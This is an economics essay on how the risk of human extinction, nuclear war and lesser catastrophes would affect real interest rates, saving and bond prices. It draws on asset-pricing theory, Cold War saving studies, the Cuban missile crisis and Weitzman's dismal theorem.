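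Unlike a partial disaster, extinction gives investors no reason to prefer bonds to shares, since both become worthless and nobody needs money afterwards. No asset protects against it, so people can respond only by consuming more before it happens.

These rates are the returns people earn if humanity survives. If extinction counts as a total loss, a bond that yields 3% when the annual risk of extinction, δ, is 1% earns only about 2% on average. Historical returns come only from years that people survived, so if savers feared extinction in the past, that fear would have raised measured returns on all assets.

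Required returns all rise by the same amount, but the prices of longer-lived assets fall by a larger proportion. With δ = 1%, a one-year bond loses about 1% of its value and a ten-year zero-coupon bond about 9.5%. A share whose required return is initially four percentage points above its dividend growth rate falls from 25 to 20 times its yearly dividend, a loss of 20% (own arithmetic).

In principle, the equity premium helps to distinguish fear of extinction from fear of a partial disaster, because only fear of a partial disaster widens it. In practice, this is limited because nobody observes the return that investors expect on shares. It is also limited because, in this model, expectations of steady faster growth would raise the returns on shares and safe assets equally, just as fear of extinction does.

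### How far the result depends on the model

Chow and colleagues argue that higher mortality risk raises real rates across all the main families of asset-pricing models. They start with the representative saver used here, then consider models with incomplete markets and models with overlapping generations, in which young savers live alongside older people who spend their savings. Each family has its own version of the Ramsey rule, with extra terms for factors such as uninsurable risk or population growth. In all of them, the risk of death raises the rate by making people discount the future more. Chow and colleagues mostly take these results from earlier papers rather than deriving them. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version of the paper still treats extinction risk and faster growth as affecting rates in the same way.

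Chow and colleagues conclude that extinction risk would raise the rate even in some models where faster growth would not. A boom may leave the rate unchanged if people care only about relative consumption or if new products keep marginal utility high, but in both cases a payment would still be useless after extinction. The risk would not raise the rate if everyone were completely short-sighted, because people who do not see extinction coming cannot react to it. If consumers are short-sighted but investors in financial markets are not, the risk still affects prices.

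A bigger limitation is that the basic argument holds the path of consumption fixed. People who can save by building capital can respond to extinction risk by consuming more now and investing less. In Barro's model with capital, technology fixes the return on investment, so extinction risk cannot raise the interest rate and instead lowers growth by δ/γ. With γ = 2 and δ = 1%, growth would be half a percentage point lower (own derivation, setting r constant in the formula above).

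Economists more usually assume that capital earns a higher return when it is scarce. The rate then rises slowly as investment falls, eventually by the full δ. Factories are hard to turn into consumption, which moves the effect back towards the fixed-consumption result. The true effect on today's yields is probably between zero and δ, and closer to δ for long-dated forward rates than for short rates.

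### One person's death and everyone's death

In a model with one representative saver, death and extinction are the same event, whereas a real person's death leaves others alive.

People can therefore pool the risk of individual death. Suppose each person has a 2% chance of dying each year and a large group puts its savings into an annuity fund. The fund invests at rate r and divides the savings of members who die among those who live, so survivors earn about r + 2%. Each member discounts the future by an extra 2% because she might die, but she also earns an extra 2% if she lives. These effects cancel, so individual death has no effect on the interest rate. Yaari's 1965 paper contains this result too. No fund can do the same for extinction, because it would have no surviving members to pay.

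Individual death also differs from extinction because it can leave heirs behind. Growiec and Prettner compare a selfish person with the head of a family who cares about her descendants' consumption as much as her own. The selfish person discounts the future by the risk of her own death plus the risk of extinction. The head of the family discounts only for extinction if births exactly replace deaths, because someone in the family will consume in her place. Growiec and Prettner also consider people who value descendants according to the genes they share. Children carry only half of a parent's genes, so they compensate only partly for the parent's death. All three kinds of people discount for the full risk of extinction.

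These differences make the argument stronger for extinction than for individual death. They also mean that the savings decisions of people who expect to die early are only an indirect guide to how people would react to extinction, and may understate that reaction. However, Growiec and Prettner stress that discounting depends on the risk people believe in, not the true risk. A terminal diagnosis is hard to ignore, but people may dismiss the chance of human extinction because it has never happened.

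They also conclude that fear of extinction makes people less patient, so they invest less in preventing it, and this paradox gives their paper its title. However, they make an exception for measures that people expect to reduce the risk. That seems to cover most of what anyone would want to fund for this purpose, so the paradox is weaker than it first appears. The exception also makes little difference to the interest rate. Money spent on prevention is not available for lending, so the rate rises whether people respond to the danger by consuming more or by funding safety research, unless the research brings δ back down.

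### Planning only for the futures that matter

Some critics deny that a sensible person would save less. They argue that she should plan as if the world will not end, because if it does, nothing she did with her money will have made any difference. Card players call this "playing to your outs". A losing player assumes that the cards she needs will come, because otherwise her choices make no difference.

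The rule is correct for choices between payments on the same future date. Someone deciding between a share and a bond that both pay in 2036 can ignore extinction, which is why price ratios and the equity premium do not change. But saving is a choice between consumption now and consumption later. Unlike chips in a card game, which have no use outside the game, a holiday this summer is worth having whether or not the world ends next year. If there is a 10% chance that it will, giving up the holiday to save means a certain loss now and only a 90% chance of a benefit later.

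The objection is more persuasive about how much people would change their behaviour. Suppose someone with forty years to live can spend 100 a year, earns no interest and has γ = 1. She learns that there is a 50% chance of extinction in five years' time, with no danger before or after. Her best plan is to spend 178 a year until then and 89 a year afterwards if the world survives. This large change benefits her only as much as a 3.7% increase in consumption in every year she lives (own arithmetic). If moving money between years is expensive or she is unsure about the forecast, she might reasonably leave her plans alone. A risk of one or two per cent a year would give her far less reason to change them.

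### Whose beliefs set the rate

Even if some people want to save less, the rate may not move much. Someone who expects the world to end can sell her bonds or borrow, but people who expect it to continue will lend to her at close to the old rate. Rates rise by the full δ only if the lenders with most of the money share her fear. In their forum post, Chow and colleagues describe asset prices as roughly a wealth-weighted average across investors. They were discussing who would gain from an AI boom, but the same averaging applies to fear of extinction.

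With γ = 1 and equal impatience, the average is exact for a one-year bond if each person's belief is weighted by their share of current consumption. Suppose people who account for 10% of consumption believe that δ is 5%, and everyone else believes it is zero. The one-year rate then rises by 0.5 percentage points, the ten-year yield by 0.41 and the thirty-year yield by 0.27 (own arithmetic). The effect shrinks at longer maturities because those who fear extinction spend their wealth early. If the world survives, their share of total wealth falls each year, and so does their influence on prices.

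Markets normally correct a mispriced asset because someone can profit from the mistake. An investor who thinks others underestimate future growth can bet on higher rates and profit when the boom arrives. An investor who thinks others underestimate the risk of extinction can make the same bet, but she makes money only if others come to share her fear while there is still time to spend the gains. Otherwise, she benefits only by consuming more beforehand, which is limited by how much she can borrow. Low real rates are therefore weaker evidence that investors are right about the risk of extinction than that they are right about future growth.

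### Recursive preferences

Chow and colleagues state without proof that recursive preferences, which treat attitudes to risk and timing separately, do not affect the relationship between extinction risk and real rates. This seems right about the direction of the effect if people consider extinction worse than survival, but it is wrong about the size.

With the ordinary utility function, how good it is to be alive doesn't affect the discount rate. Someone who loves life and someone who barely tolerates it have the same marginal utility at the same level of consumption, so both discount by δ. With recursive preferences, the value of a payment also depends on how good the rest of the saver's life will be in the state where she receives it, compared with other states. A bond pays only if humanity survives, which is the good outcome. A saver who strongly dislikes risk to her whole future cares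 less about extra money in good outcomes, so she discounts the bond by more than δ.

Research on individual mortality supports this. Antoine Bommier and co-authors found that when life has a positive value, greater risk aversion makes people save less. Consuming more while young makes an early death less of a loss.

The usual recursive formula, named after Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, needs care here. Let ψ be the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which no longer has to equal 1/γ. If extinct futures simply drop out of the saver's average, each percentage point of δ changes the rate by

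(1 − 1/ψ) / (1 − γ)

percentage points (own derivation). This equals one in the ordinary case, where ψ = 1/γ. With ψ = 2 and γ = 5, which are fairly typical values in finance, it equals −0.125, so extinction risk would slightly lower the rate. But this reversal comes from a hidden assumption. When γ is above one, dropping extinct futures from the average amounts to treating extinction as better than any possible life.

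Giving extinction the lowest possible value does not work either, because even a tiny chance of it would then make the saver's whole future worthless to her. The model needs an explicit assumption about how bad extinction is. Anyone who applies recursive preferences to the value of life, as Juan Carlos Córdoba and Marla Ripoll did in 2017, has to make the same kind of assumption about death.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how bad the saver considers extinction. With ψ = 2 and γ = 5 as before, if she considers it as bad as surviving with 10% less consumption for ever, each percentage point of δ adds about 1.6 points to the rate. If she considers it as bad as losing half of her consumption for ever, each point adds about 18 (own derivation, for small δ). Most people would presumably consider extinction worse than that. The one-for-one effect in r = ρ + δ + γg is therefore specific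 to the ordinary utility function, and with these preferences the effect could be many times larger.

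## Evidence from nuclear fear and from expected death

For about four decades, many people believed that a nuclear war could kill everyone, so the Cold War is the closest thing to a test of the extinction argument. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, argued that fear of nuclear war reduces saving in this way. He and later researchers measured saving rather than interest rates, so they tested only the first half of the argument, that people who expect extinction want to save less. If people want to save less, either saving falls or the interest rate rises until they save as much as before.

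### Saving and the fear of nuclear war

Slemrod added a measure of the nuclear threat to a standard equation for US private saving since the Second World War. One measure was the Doomsday Clock, which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* set closer to midnight when they think nuclear war has become more likely. Another was an index of press coverage of nuclear war. In every version of the test, saving was lower when the threat was greater, and the effect was large and statistically significant.

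He did not regard these tests as conclusive. The editors moved the clock only eleven times between 1947 and 1984, so there are few changes in danger to compare with saving. Anything else that changed slowly over the same decades, such as pensions or the age of the population, could produce a similar correlation. The clock is also a crude guide to what people felt at any given moment. It stayed at seven minutes to midnight from 1960 to 1963, throughout the Cuban missile crisis.

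Russett and colleagues (1994), in *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings*, assembled a series of opinion polls on how likely Americans thought nuclear war was. Using both the polls and the Doomsday Clock, they found that expectations of war significantly reduced saving in much of the period from 1948 to 1993, though apparently not in all of it.

Polls are useful here only if the answers follow real events. They seem to, since Mueller (1979), in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, found that public concern about a third world war rose during crises and fell in calmer periods. But crises can reduce saving for reasons unrelated to extinction. When the Korean War began in 1950, American households rushed to buy goods because they expected to live through a shortage, as many had in the previous war.

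Slemrod (1990), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared nineteen rich countries in 1981–84. Where the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10 percentage points higher, the net private saving rate was on average 4.1 points lower, holding other influences on saving constant. Comparing countries has an advantage in theory, because a country with more fear of war can borrow from countries with less, so its fear should reduce its saving without raising its interest rate much.

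The size of this estimate is hard to believe. If only the additional 10% of people changed their behaviour, and they had average incomes, each would have to reduce saving by 41% of income (own arithmetic). Few households have the assets or credit to do that for long. The estimate also fits badly with US data. In Gallup polls cited by Russett and Slemrod, the share of Americans who feared nuclear war fell from 52% in 1983 to 29% in 1989. By Slemrod's estimate, the saving rate should then have risen by about 9 points (own arithmetic), but American private saving fell over the decade. The comparison is rough, because the polls were about nuclear war, the estimate is about world war, and much else changed in those years. Still, the gap is so large that the estimate probably reflects some other difference between the nineteen countries.

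A third approach compares individuals. Russett and Slemrod (1993), in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. Chow and colleagues give the sample as 431 Americans. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be adding to their savings, as opposed to drawing them down. More fearful people also reported less favourable changes in their saving and planned to save less relative to their current saving. These relationships remained after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

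Some people may be gloomy about everything and also bad at saving, which could explain the link between fear of war and low saving. The psychological controls help address this, and so does the result for changes in saving, because a lifelong habit of spending would affect the level of someone's saving more than the change in it. But by October 1990 the US was in recession and had troops in the Gulf, so a family worried about losing its income might have reported both less saving and more fear of war.

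Chow and colleagues cite this research in support of their theory, but they reverse the US results, saying that people with more fear save more. The error may come from the Doomsday Clock, which shows more minutes to midnight when the danger is lower. A positive correlation between those minutes and saving therefore means that saving is lower when fear is higher.

The three approaches have different weaknesses, but their results all point in the direction the extinction argument predicts. They are not fully independent, since Slemrod or Russett took part in every study. It seems more likely than not that fear of nuclear war reduced saving somewhat, but the estimates are a poor guide to how much.

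### People who expect to die early

Research on individual mortality has better data, because people's life expectancies differ and sometimes change suddenly. Rawley Heimer, Kristian Myrseth and Raphael Schoenle (2019) surveyed Americans about their chances of survival. Chow and colleagues report that people who were more pessimistic about those chances saved a smaller share of their income, even after controls for risk attitudes, cognitive ability and socioeconomic factors. Heimer and his co-authors also found that people tend to overestimate both their risk of dying in the next few years and their chance of reaching a very old age.

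This evidence is closer to the theory than a comparison of sick and healthy people, because in the theory people decide how much to save based on the risk they believe they face. The weakness is again that beliefs and saving could share a cause. People who smoke, or whose parents died young, may differ from others in ways that the controls do not capture.

Two studies from Malawi reviewed by Chow and colleagues come closer to an experiment. Victoria Baranov and Hans-Peter Kohler (2018) compared places that received a new AIDS therapy earlier with places that received it later. Where the therapy raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. However, the therapy also kept people healthy enough to work, and higher earnings could have increased saving without any change in how far ahead they planned.

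Alberto Ciancio and co-authors (2020) avoided this problem by changing only what people believed. Many Malawians expected to die sooner than the statistics implied, so the researchers gave some of them more accurate information. Those who learned they could expect to live longer invested more in farming and livestock, which are important ways of saving in rural Malawi. Because nobody's health had changed at that point, this is probably the best evidence that a longer expected life by itself makes people save more.

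Evidence suggests that people also get less education when they expect to die younger. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey (2013) studied people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder that reduces life expectancy to around 60. Those who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Seema Jayachandran and Adriana Lleras-Muney (2009) studied Sri Lanka, where deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953, and found that each additional year of life expectancy raised years of education by 3%.

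Education is in one way a better comparison with extinction than saving is. People who expect to die early may still save money to leave to their children, which weakens the effect of expected death on saving, but they cannot leave their children a degree. The Huntington's result still overstates the effect of a shorter life, because the disease usually disables people years before it kills them. Someone who expects to stop working at 45 has less reason to pay for college even if she expects to live to 60.

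All these studies measure how one person, or at most one community, responds while the interest rate stays roughly the same. They therefore support the claim that people who expect to die want to save less, but they can't show how far bond prices would fall if everyone wanted to save less at once.

The evidence also comes from risks that people had seen for themselves, unlike extinction. Malawians had watched neighbours die of AIDS, and the patients in the Huntington's study usually had a parent with the disease.

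### Real rates before and after the bomb

If nuclear fear changed saving, it should also have changed interest rates. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott made this point in 1988 as an objection to Rietz's theory that the risk of a survivable disaster keeps safe rates low. They argued that the danger of nuclear war must have been lower before 1945 than after it, and higher before the Cuban missile crisis than afterwards. Fear of another depression was probably strong just after the Second World War and then faded. Real rates did not move with these dangers as Rietz's theory required.

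The long-run averages give them some support. In Barro's data, US government bills earned an average real return of 1.5% a year from 1880 to 2004 and 1.4% from 1954 to 2004. That implies about 1.6% for 1880 to 1953 (own arithmetic), so the average hardly changed in the nuclear age. This is also some evidence against the view that investors equated nuclear war with extinction, because the rate should then have risen.

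But these averages are too imprecise to settle much. Real returns on bills varied a great deal before 1954, mostly because of unexpected inflation and deflation, so the averages could easily hide a true change of more than a percentage point (own calculation from the standard deviations in Barro's data). Under the extinction formula, one extra point corresponds to an extinction risk of 1% a year, so investors could have believed in a risk that large without the averages clearly showing it. Over 45 years of Cold War, that risk would have meant a 36% chance of human extinction (own arithmetic).

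Shorter periods are no easier to interpret. In the early 1980s, fear of nuclear war and real interest rates were both unusually high, which is consistent with the extinction effect. But the Federal Reserve was also raising rates to fight inflation, which is enough to explain the high real rates.

Barro replied to Mehra and Prescott that a nuclear threat raises the chance of disaster, which lowers yields, but also the chance that governments would default during a disaster, which raises yields. The net effect could be small even if investors were very frightened.

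In Barro's own model, this reply works only if defaults become much more common. With γ = 4 and bills that partially default in 40% of disasters, each percentage point of disaster probability lowers the expected return on bills by 5.3 points. If the bomb raised the yearly probability of disaster from Barro's 1.7% to 2.5%, with the same range of losses, the share of disasters that cause default would have to rise from 40% to about 86% to keep the yield on bills unchanged. Above a probability of about 2.9%, the yield would fall even if every disaster caused a default, because Barro assumes that a defaulting bill loses only as large a share of its value as the economy does (own arithmetic, from his list of disasters).

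The reply is therefore more convincing if a nuclear war would hurt bondholders much more than it hurt the surviving economy. That is plausible for US Treasuries, since a war that destroyed Washington might leave nobody able to collect taxes or keep the records of who owned what. But this explanation makes the theory hard to test, because Barro's model can fit a rise, a fall or no change in yields after 1945, depending on how much default one assumes investors expected.

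### Markets in the Cuban missile crisis

A sudden crisis should be more informative than averages over decades, because fewer other things change in a week. The Cuban missile crisis lasted from 16 to 28 October 1962. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*, Smith calls it the closest the world has come to a nuclear world war, and quotes Robert McNamara, then US defence secretary, as having thought "I might never see another Saturday night". According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even.

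Investors did not act as though they agreed. Kennedy announced the discovery of the missiles on the evening of Monday 22 October. Time magazine reported that the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by 10.54 points the next day, its biggest drop in four months. The index had stood at about 569, so it lost a little under 2%. Burdekin and Siklos (2020) studied share prices in the US, Canada and Mexico. They found that US prices showed a clear statistical break that day, but that the market had fallen by more on some days earlier in the year.

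Burdekin and Siklos then looked only at the worst 1% of returns. On those days, greater uncertainty in the US had a significant negative effect of similar size on shares in all three countries. Nuclear fear may therefore have mattered more than the averages suggest. Even so, Burdekin and Siklos (2022) conclude in a later version that markets saw very little risk of the crisis ending in the use of nuclear weapons.

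Lars Christensen, an economist at Danske Bank, drew a similar conclusion. In City AM's *The S&P500 says the Cuban missile crisis never happened*, he notes that the S&P 500 was flat over the thirteen days of the crisis and argues that shares would have collapsed if the world had really been on the brink of nuclear war. But the public did not know about the missiles for the first six days, so only the last week is evidence of what ordinary investors feared.

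A bigger problem is that fear of extinction gives people little reason to sell shares during a crisis that will be over within days. Sellers would have little time to use the money before the crisis ended, and a nuclear war would make cash as worthless as shares. They might as well keep the shares in case everyone survived. A calm stock market is therefore consistent both with investors thinking war was unlikely and with investors thinking it would leave no survivors.

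Bond yields have the same weakness, although in principle they are very sensitive to a short crisis. The ten-year Treasury yield stayed just below 4% from September to November 1962, and the three-month bill yield stayed below 3%, according to the Federal Reserve's monthly averages. Under the simple formula, the ten-year yield would have risen by about 4 percentage points if savers had put the chance of extinction that week at one in three. Even a 1% chance would have raised the ten-year yield by 0.1 points and the three-month yield by 4 points (own arithmetic). A monthly average could hide a jump that lasted a few days, but probably not one as large as Kennedy's odds would imply.

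The formula assumes that people can move consumption freely from one week to another, which they can't do in a real crisis. The bill yield therefore shouldn't be taken literally as a sign that savers saw almost no chance of extinction. The formula is much better suited to a danger spread over years, when people have time to spend the money.

Purchases during the crisis are better evidence of what people expected than the level of share prices. Time reported that speculators in Asia and Europe rushed to exchange their currencies for gold, which reached its highest London price of the year. Other speculators expected shortages and pushed up the futures prices of sugar, grains, copper, rubber and cotton. These purchases would be useless if everyone died. The buyers were preparing for a war that they would survive, in which goods would be scarce and money would lose value. Gold rose to only $35.175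 an ounce, 0.5% above the official price of $35, but central banks were selling gold in London to hold the price down.

Comparing companies leads to the same conclusion. Chow and colleagues cite a 2021 study by David Finer, who used intelligence assessments that were secret during the crisis to work out which company headquarters were most exposed to missiles in Cuba. Shares in the more exposed companies fell further. Extinction would have destroyed every company, so it gave investors no reason to prefer one company's shares to another's. The difference makes sense only if investors feared a war that would destroy some cities and spare others, or lesser dangers, such as an invasion of Cuba, that would also have hurt companies in the south-east more.

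### What savers thought a nuclear war would do

The evidence on saving seems to favour the extinction effect, while commodity buying in 1962 suggests that investors expected to survive. Both findings can be true, because people might have expected to die in a nuclear war without expecting everyone else to die. They would then have had less reason to save, even though bonds could still have been valuable to survivors. Wealthy investors, who influence prices most, may also have had different expectations from the people pollsters telephoned.

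Chow and colleagues accept that even a full-scale nuclear war might not kill everyone. Scientists still disagree about the severity of nuclear winter, the cooling and loss of harvests caused by smoke from burning cities. Chow and colleagues therefore suggest that research on nuclear fear may belong with the literature on survivable disasters rather than extinction. Standard theory predicts that people who fear a survivable disaster will save more, as long as they expect their savings to keep some value, but the studies found that people who feared nuclear war saved less.

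One explanation is that people expected to survive but to lose their savings. A family that expected banks to close and money to become worthless had good reason to spend its income on tinned food, fuel and tools. National accounts treat nearly all of these purchases as consumption, so the measured saving rate would fall even though the family was setting aside more for the future. A family that expected to die and spent its income on a holiday would lower the measured rate in the same way.

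The surveys did not separate these families either. The cross-country data recorded whether people thought a world war was likely, and the American surveys measured fear of nuclear war. Predicting a frightened saver's behavior from the theory also requires knowing her chance of surviving the war, how poor she would be afterwards and what her bonds would pay.

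## Catastrophes between a large loss and extinction

In the theory, catastrophes of almost equal size can have opposite effects on the interest rate. If people survive a disaster, a safe bond is worth more to them the more consumption the disaster destroys, and the formula puts no upper limit on the bond's value. If nobody survives, the bond is worth nothing. The risk of losing 99.9% of consumption should therefore lower the interest rate enormously, while the risk of losing all of it, with no survivors, should raise the rate.

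The table shows the lowest probability at which a disaster lowers the safe rate by one percentage point if bonds pay in full (own arithmetic).

| Loss b | Marginal utility, γ = 2 | Yearly chance that lowers the rate by one point | Marginal utility, γ = 4 | Yearly chance that lowers the rate by one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 1 in 300 | 16 times | 1 in 1,500 |
| 90% | 100 times | 1 in 9,900 | 10,000 times | 1 in 1 million |
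| 99% | 10,000 times | 1 in 1 million | 100 million times | 1 in 10 billion |

A disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 10 billion would happen roughly once in the age of the universe. Extinction would need a probability of 1% a year to move the real interest rate by the same amount in the other direction.

The problem is that the assumed marginal utility, C^(−γ), grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, as if people could get ever hungrier without dying. People die well before their consumption reaches zero, and an extra unit is then worth nothing to them. A realistic curve would rise as consumption fell towards the minimum needed to survive, then drop to zero below it.

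Economists leave out the drop because it rarely matters for the income changes they study. The largest fall that Barro and Ursua mention is in German GDP per person, which was down 74% by 1946. The curve is entirely extrapolated for losses greater than about three-quarters.

### Averages that have no limit

Extreme losses are unlikely, but whether it is safe to ignore them depends on how quickly the probability of a loss falls as its size increases.

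Barro and Tao Jin (2011) measured disasters by the ratio of normal consumption to consumption in the disaster, which is 2 for a 50% loss and 10 for a 90% loss. Among large disasters, the chance that this ratio exceeds some number z falls roughly in proportion to z^(−α). Barro and Ursua estimate α at 4.2 using consumption and 3.5 using GDP. Marginal utility rises with the same ratio to the power γ, so its average is finite only if γ is smaller than α. If γ is 4, the safe rate is finite under the consumption estimate but minus infinity under the GDP estimate. Both estimates have standard errors of about one, which is too large to tell which is right.

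The same thing can happen in a model without disasters. Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, showed that expected utility under constant relative risk aversion may fail to exist after small changes in what people know about the probabilities. In the example that later writers took up, growth follows a normal distribution, but people have to estimate its variance from past data.

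If people knew the variance, the chance that the logarithm of consumption falls by x would shrink like e^(−x²/2σ²). Marginal utility grows more slowly, like e^(γx), so its average would be finite and give the familiar deduction of ½γ²σ². But people who have seen only n years of growth must allow for the true variance being larger than it looks. Averaging over the possible variances turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, in which the chance of a fall of x shrinks only like x^(−n). Because an exponential eventually outgrows any power, average marginal utility is then infinite for any γ above zero, however many years of data people have.

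Weitzman (2007), in *Subjective Expectations and Asset-Return Puzzles*, argued that this reverses the puzzles of the low safe rate and the high return on shares. Once people are unsure of the economy's structure, the puzzle is why the safe rate is not much lower and the return on shares not much higher.

Weitzman (2009) then applied the idea to climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, where he called the result the dismal theorem. He assumed a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He admitted that these numbers were extremely crude. Past experience is little guide to how much people could still consume in such a world. He argued that these scenarios could matter more to climate policy than the choice of discount rate.

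### Putting a limit on marginal utility

Weitzman gets a finite answer by setting a minimum level of consumption based on the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate this value from the extra pay people demand for taking small risks of death. If a worker wants $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million.

Let V be this value as a multiple of yearly consumption. With γ = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + V) of today's consumption. Weitzman's rough figure for an individual life is V = 100, which puts the floor at about 1% and caps marginal utility at about 10,000 times its normal level. He thinks V should be much higher for civilisation as a whole. V = 1,000 puts the floor at 0.1% and the cap at about a million times the normal level.

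This makes the result finite, but its size depends almost entirely on V. If a catastrophe cut consumption to the floor and bonds still paid in full, a yearly chance of 1 in a million would lower the safe rate by one percentage point with the first cap, and a chance of 1 in 100 million would have the same effect with the second (own arithmetic).

Pricing a bond this way raises another problem. Weitzman describes the floor as the level below which people die, yet he keeps marginal utility at the cap for every outcome below it, so a payment to the dead counts for 10,000 times as much as a payment to people living normally. A very high number may be reasonable for his purpose, since he uses the price of a sure payment as a stand-in for the cost of uncertainty in general. For an actual bond, payments below the floor should be valued at zero.

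The severity of a catastrophe does not by itself determine how much a bond is worth in it. With V = 1,000 and γ = 2, Weitzman calculates that people would give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ended all life. The same chance of extinction within a year raises the one-year rate by only half a percentage point.

### Objections to the dismal theorem

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepts that Weitzman makes an important point about the choice of probability distributions. But he concludes that the theorem holds only under special conditions that many kinds of uncertainty do not meet. For example, if people know that losses cannot exceed some limit, the expected loss is no longer infinite.

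The infinity can also come from outcomes that make no physical sense. With a century of growth data and γ = 4, marginal utility starts to rise faster than probability falls only when consumption is below one fifty-billionth of its normal level (own arithmetic), where nobody could be alive to hold a bond. For an economy with a long record, a floor on consumption at any level that keeps people alive removes the problem. Weitzman agrees that enough data make the extreme outcomes negligible for any given floor, but he thinks too little is known about extreme warming for that.

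His main reply is that even without the infinity, the answer still depends on limits that nobody knows how to set. The calculations with V = 100 and V = 1,000 make this convincing. But it is also a reason to distrust any precise number, including a very large one. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

Market prices are also hard to reconcile with the theorem. If savers gave much weight to disasters in which they kept only 1% of their consumption and their bonds still paid, safe real rates would be far below zero. Yields on inflation-linked Treasuries are close to 3%, so savers either consider such disasters practically impossible or do not expect to be paid if one happens. The second explanation seems at least as plausible, since a government that had lost 99% of its tax base would probably not pay its creditors in full.

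### How much the bond must still pay

Suppose a bond promises one unit next year and pays only R in a catastrophe. Without a catastrophe, the payment has its normal value. In one, the bond pays R units, each worth (1 − b)^(−γ) times as much as normal. The price is therefore

bond price = e^(−(ρ + γg)) × [(1 − p) + p·R·(1 − b)^(−γ)]

and, for small p, the yield is

yield = ρ + γg − p(R·(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1)

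A catastrophe lowers the yield only if R·(1 − b)^(−γ) is greater than one. Setting R = 1 gives the earlier formula for a partial disaster. In an extinction the product is zero, so the yield rises by the full probability of extinction, as found earlier. The jump at total loss disappears because the formula now depends on what a payment is worth to someone, not just on the size of the loss.

Fear of a disaster lowers the bond yield if the fraction bondholders expect to recover, R, is greater than (1 − b)^γ, where b is the fraction of consumption destroyed and γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. It raises the yield if R is smaller. If a disaster destroys 30% of consumption and γ = 4, the threshold is 0.7^4, or about 24%. With γ = 2, the threshold is 49%.

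The threshold falls quickly as losses grow. For a 90% loss, it is 1% with γ = 2 and 0.01% with γ = 4. A bond that loses the same percentage as the economy, as Barro assumes for bonds that default, passes the test whenever γ is above one.

Italy came close to the threshold in the Second World War. Its GDP per person fell by 45% in Barro's data, which puts the threshold at 30% with γ = 2 and 9% with γ = 4. Inflation between 1943 and 1945 left Italian bills with less than a quarter of their real value. A saver who had foreseen this would have demanded a higher yield with γ = 2, but might have accepted a lower one with γ = 4 (own arithmetic).

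The condition applies to the yield, which is calculated as if the bond will pay what it promises. The expected return is the yield minus the expected loss, p(1 − R), so the disaster changes it by −p·R·((1 − b)^(−γ) − 1). This is negative whenever the survivors are poorer and the bond pays anything. For a bond that pays 10% of what it promises after a 30% loss, the disaster raises the yield but lowers the expected return.

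### Catastrophes that kill people and spare output

So far, catastrophes have either spared everyone or killed everyone. Most real ones fall in between. Suppose a catastrophe kills a share k of the population at random, and let b be the loss to each survivor. A saver with no heirs values a payment only if she is alive to receive it, so the test becomes

(1 − k)·R·(1 − b)^(−γ) > 1

If the survivors are no poorer and the bond pays in full, the left side is 1 − k. The yield then rises by p × k, which is a smaller version of the extinction effect.

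Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, model catastrophes like the influenza pandemic of 1918–19, which killed 4% to 5% of people in Europe and the US but, in their account, hardly changed survivors' consumption. They value a lost life at seven times lifetime consumption, the middle of a range of estimates from three to ten. With γ = 2, a death is then as bad as an 88% fall in that person's consumption, and a pandemic that kills 5% of people is as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption.

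A catastrophe that cuts everyone's consumption by 26% is as bad as one that kills 5% of people and leaves the rest unaffected, but the two move interest rates in opposite directions. Each percentage point of yearly probability lowers the safe rate by 0.82 points for the consumption loss and raises it by 0.05 points for the deaths (own arithmetic).

In one of Martin and Pindyck's calculations, a pandemic occurs every fifty years on average and kills 4% of people. Society would permanently give up around 10% of its consumption to eliminate such pandemics, but they raise the rate at which people discount consumption they must be alive to enjoy by only 0.08 percentage points (own arithmetic). Martin and Pindyck concede that their value of life is probably too high for deaths on this scale, because multiplied by the US population it is about four times the present value of forty years of US output.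 A lower value would reduce the 10% figure but would not change the 0.08 percentage points.

Their equivalence between deaths and lost consumption should not be used to price bonds. With γ = 2, their formula makes an extra dollar worth eight times as much after its owner's death as before it (own derivation), although they start by assuming that money is worth less to the dead. Fear of a pandemic would then lower interest rates because the formula wrongly treats money as more valuable after death.

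Even the small increase of p × k may be an overestimate, because heirs and annuity funds can offset the risk of dying in a catastrophe that kills half of humanity, though not in one that kills everybody.

Changes in survivors' consumption usually affect the yield more than the deaths do. Martin and Pindyck hold survivors' consumption constant, but note that some economists assume survivors inherit from the dead and become richer, while others would expect a shortage of workers to make them poorer. When half of all people die and bonds pay in full, the yield falls if survivors lose more than about 16% of their consumption with γ = 4, or 29% with γ = 2. In a war that halves survivors' consumption and kills 10% of people, the deaths have little effect on the bond. With γ = 4, they reduce the value of a payment from 16 times normal to 14.4 times (own arithmetic).

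### Interest rates after pandemics and wars

Jordà, Singh and Taylor (2022) found in *Longer-run Economic Consequences of Pandemics* that real returns on assets stayed substantially lower for decades after major pandemics. Their evidence, described in *History shows COVID-19's economic fallout may be with us for decades* (2020), covers European government debt yields going back to the fourteenth century and 15 pandemics that each killed at least 100,000 people. After wars, by contrast, real rates tended to stay high for 30 to 40 years, according to their column for VoxEU.

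Their explanation is that a pandemic kills workers but leaves fields, buildings and tools standing. Each survivor has more capital to work with, so capital earns less and labour earns more. Wages did rise after the Black Death. A war destroys capital, which makes the remaining capital more profitable.

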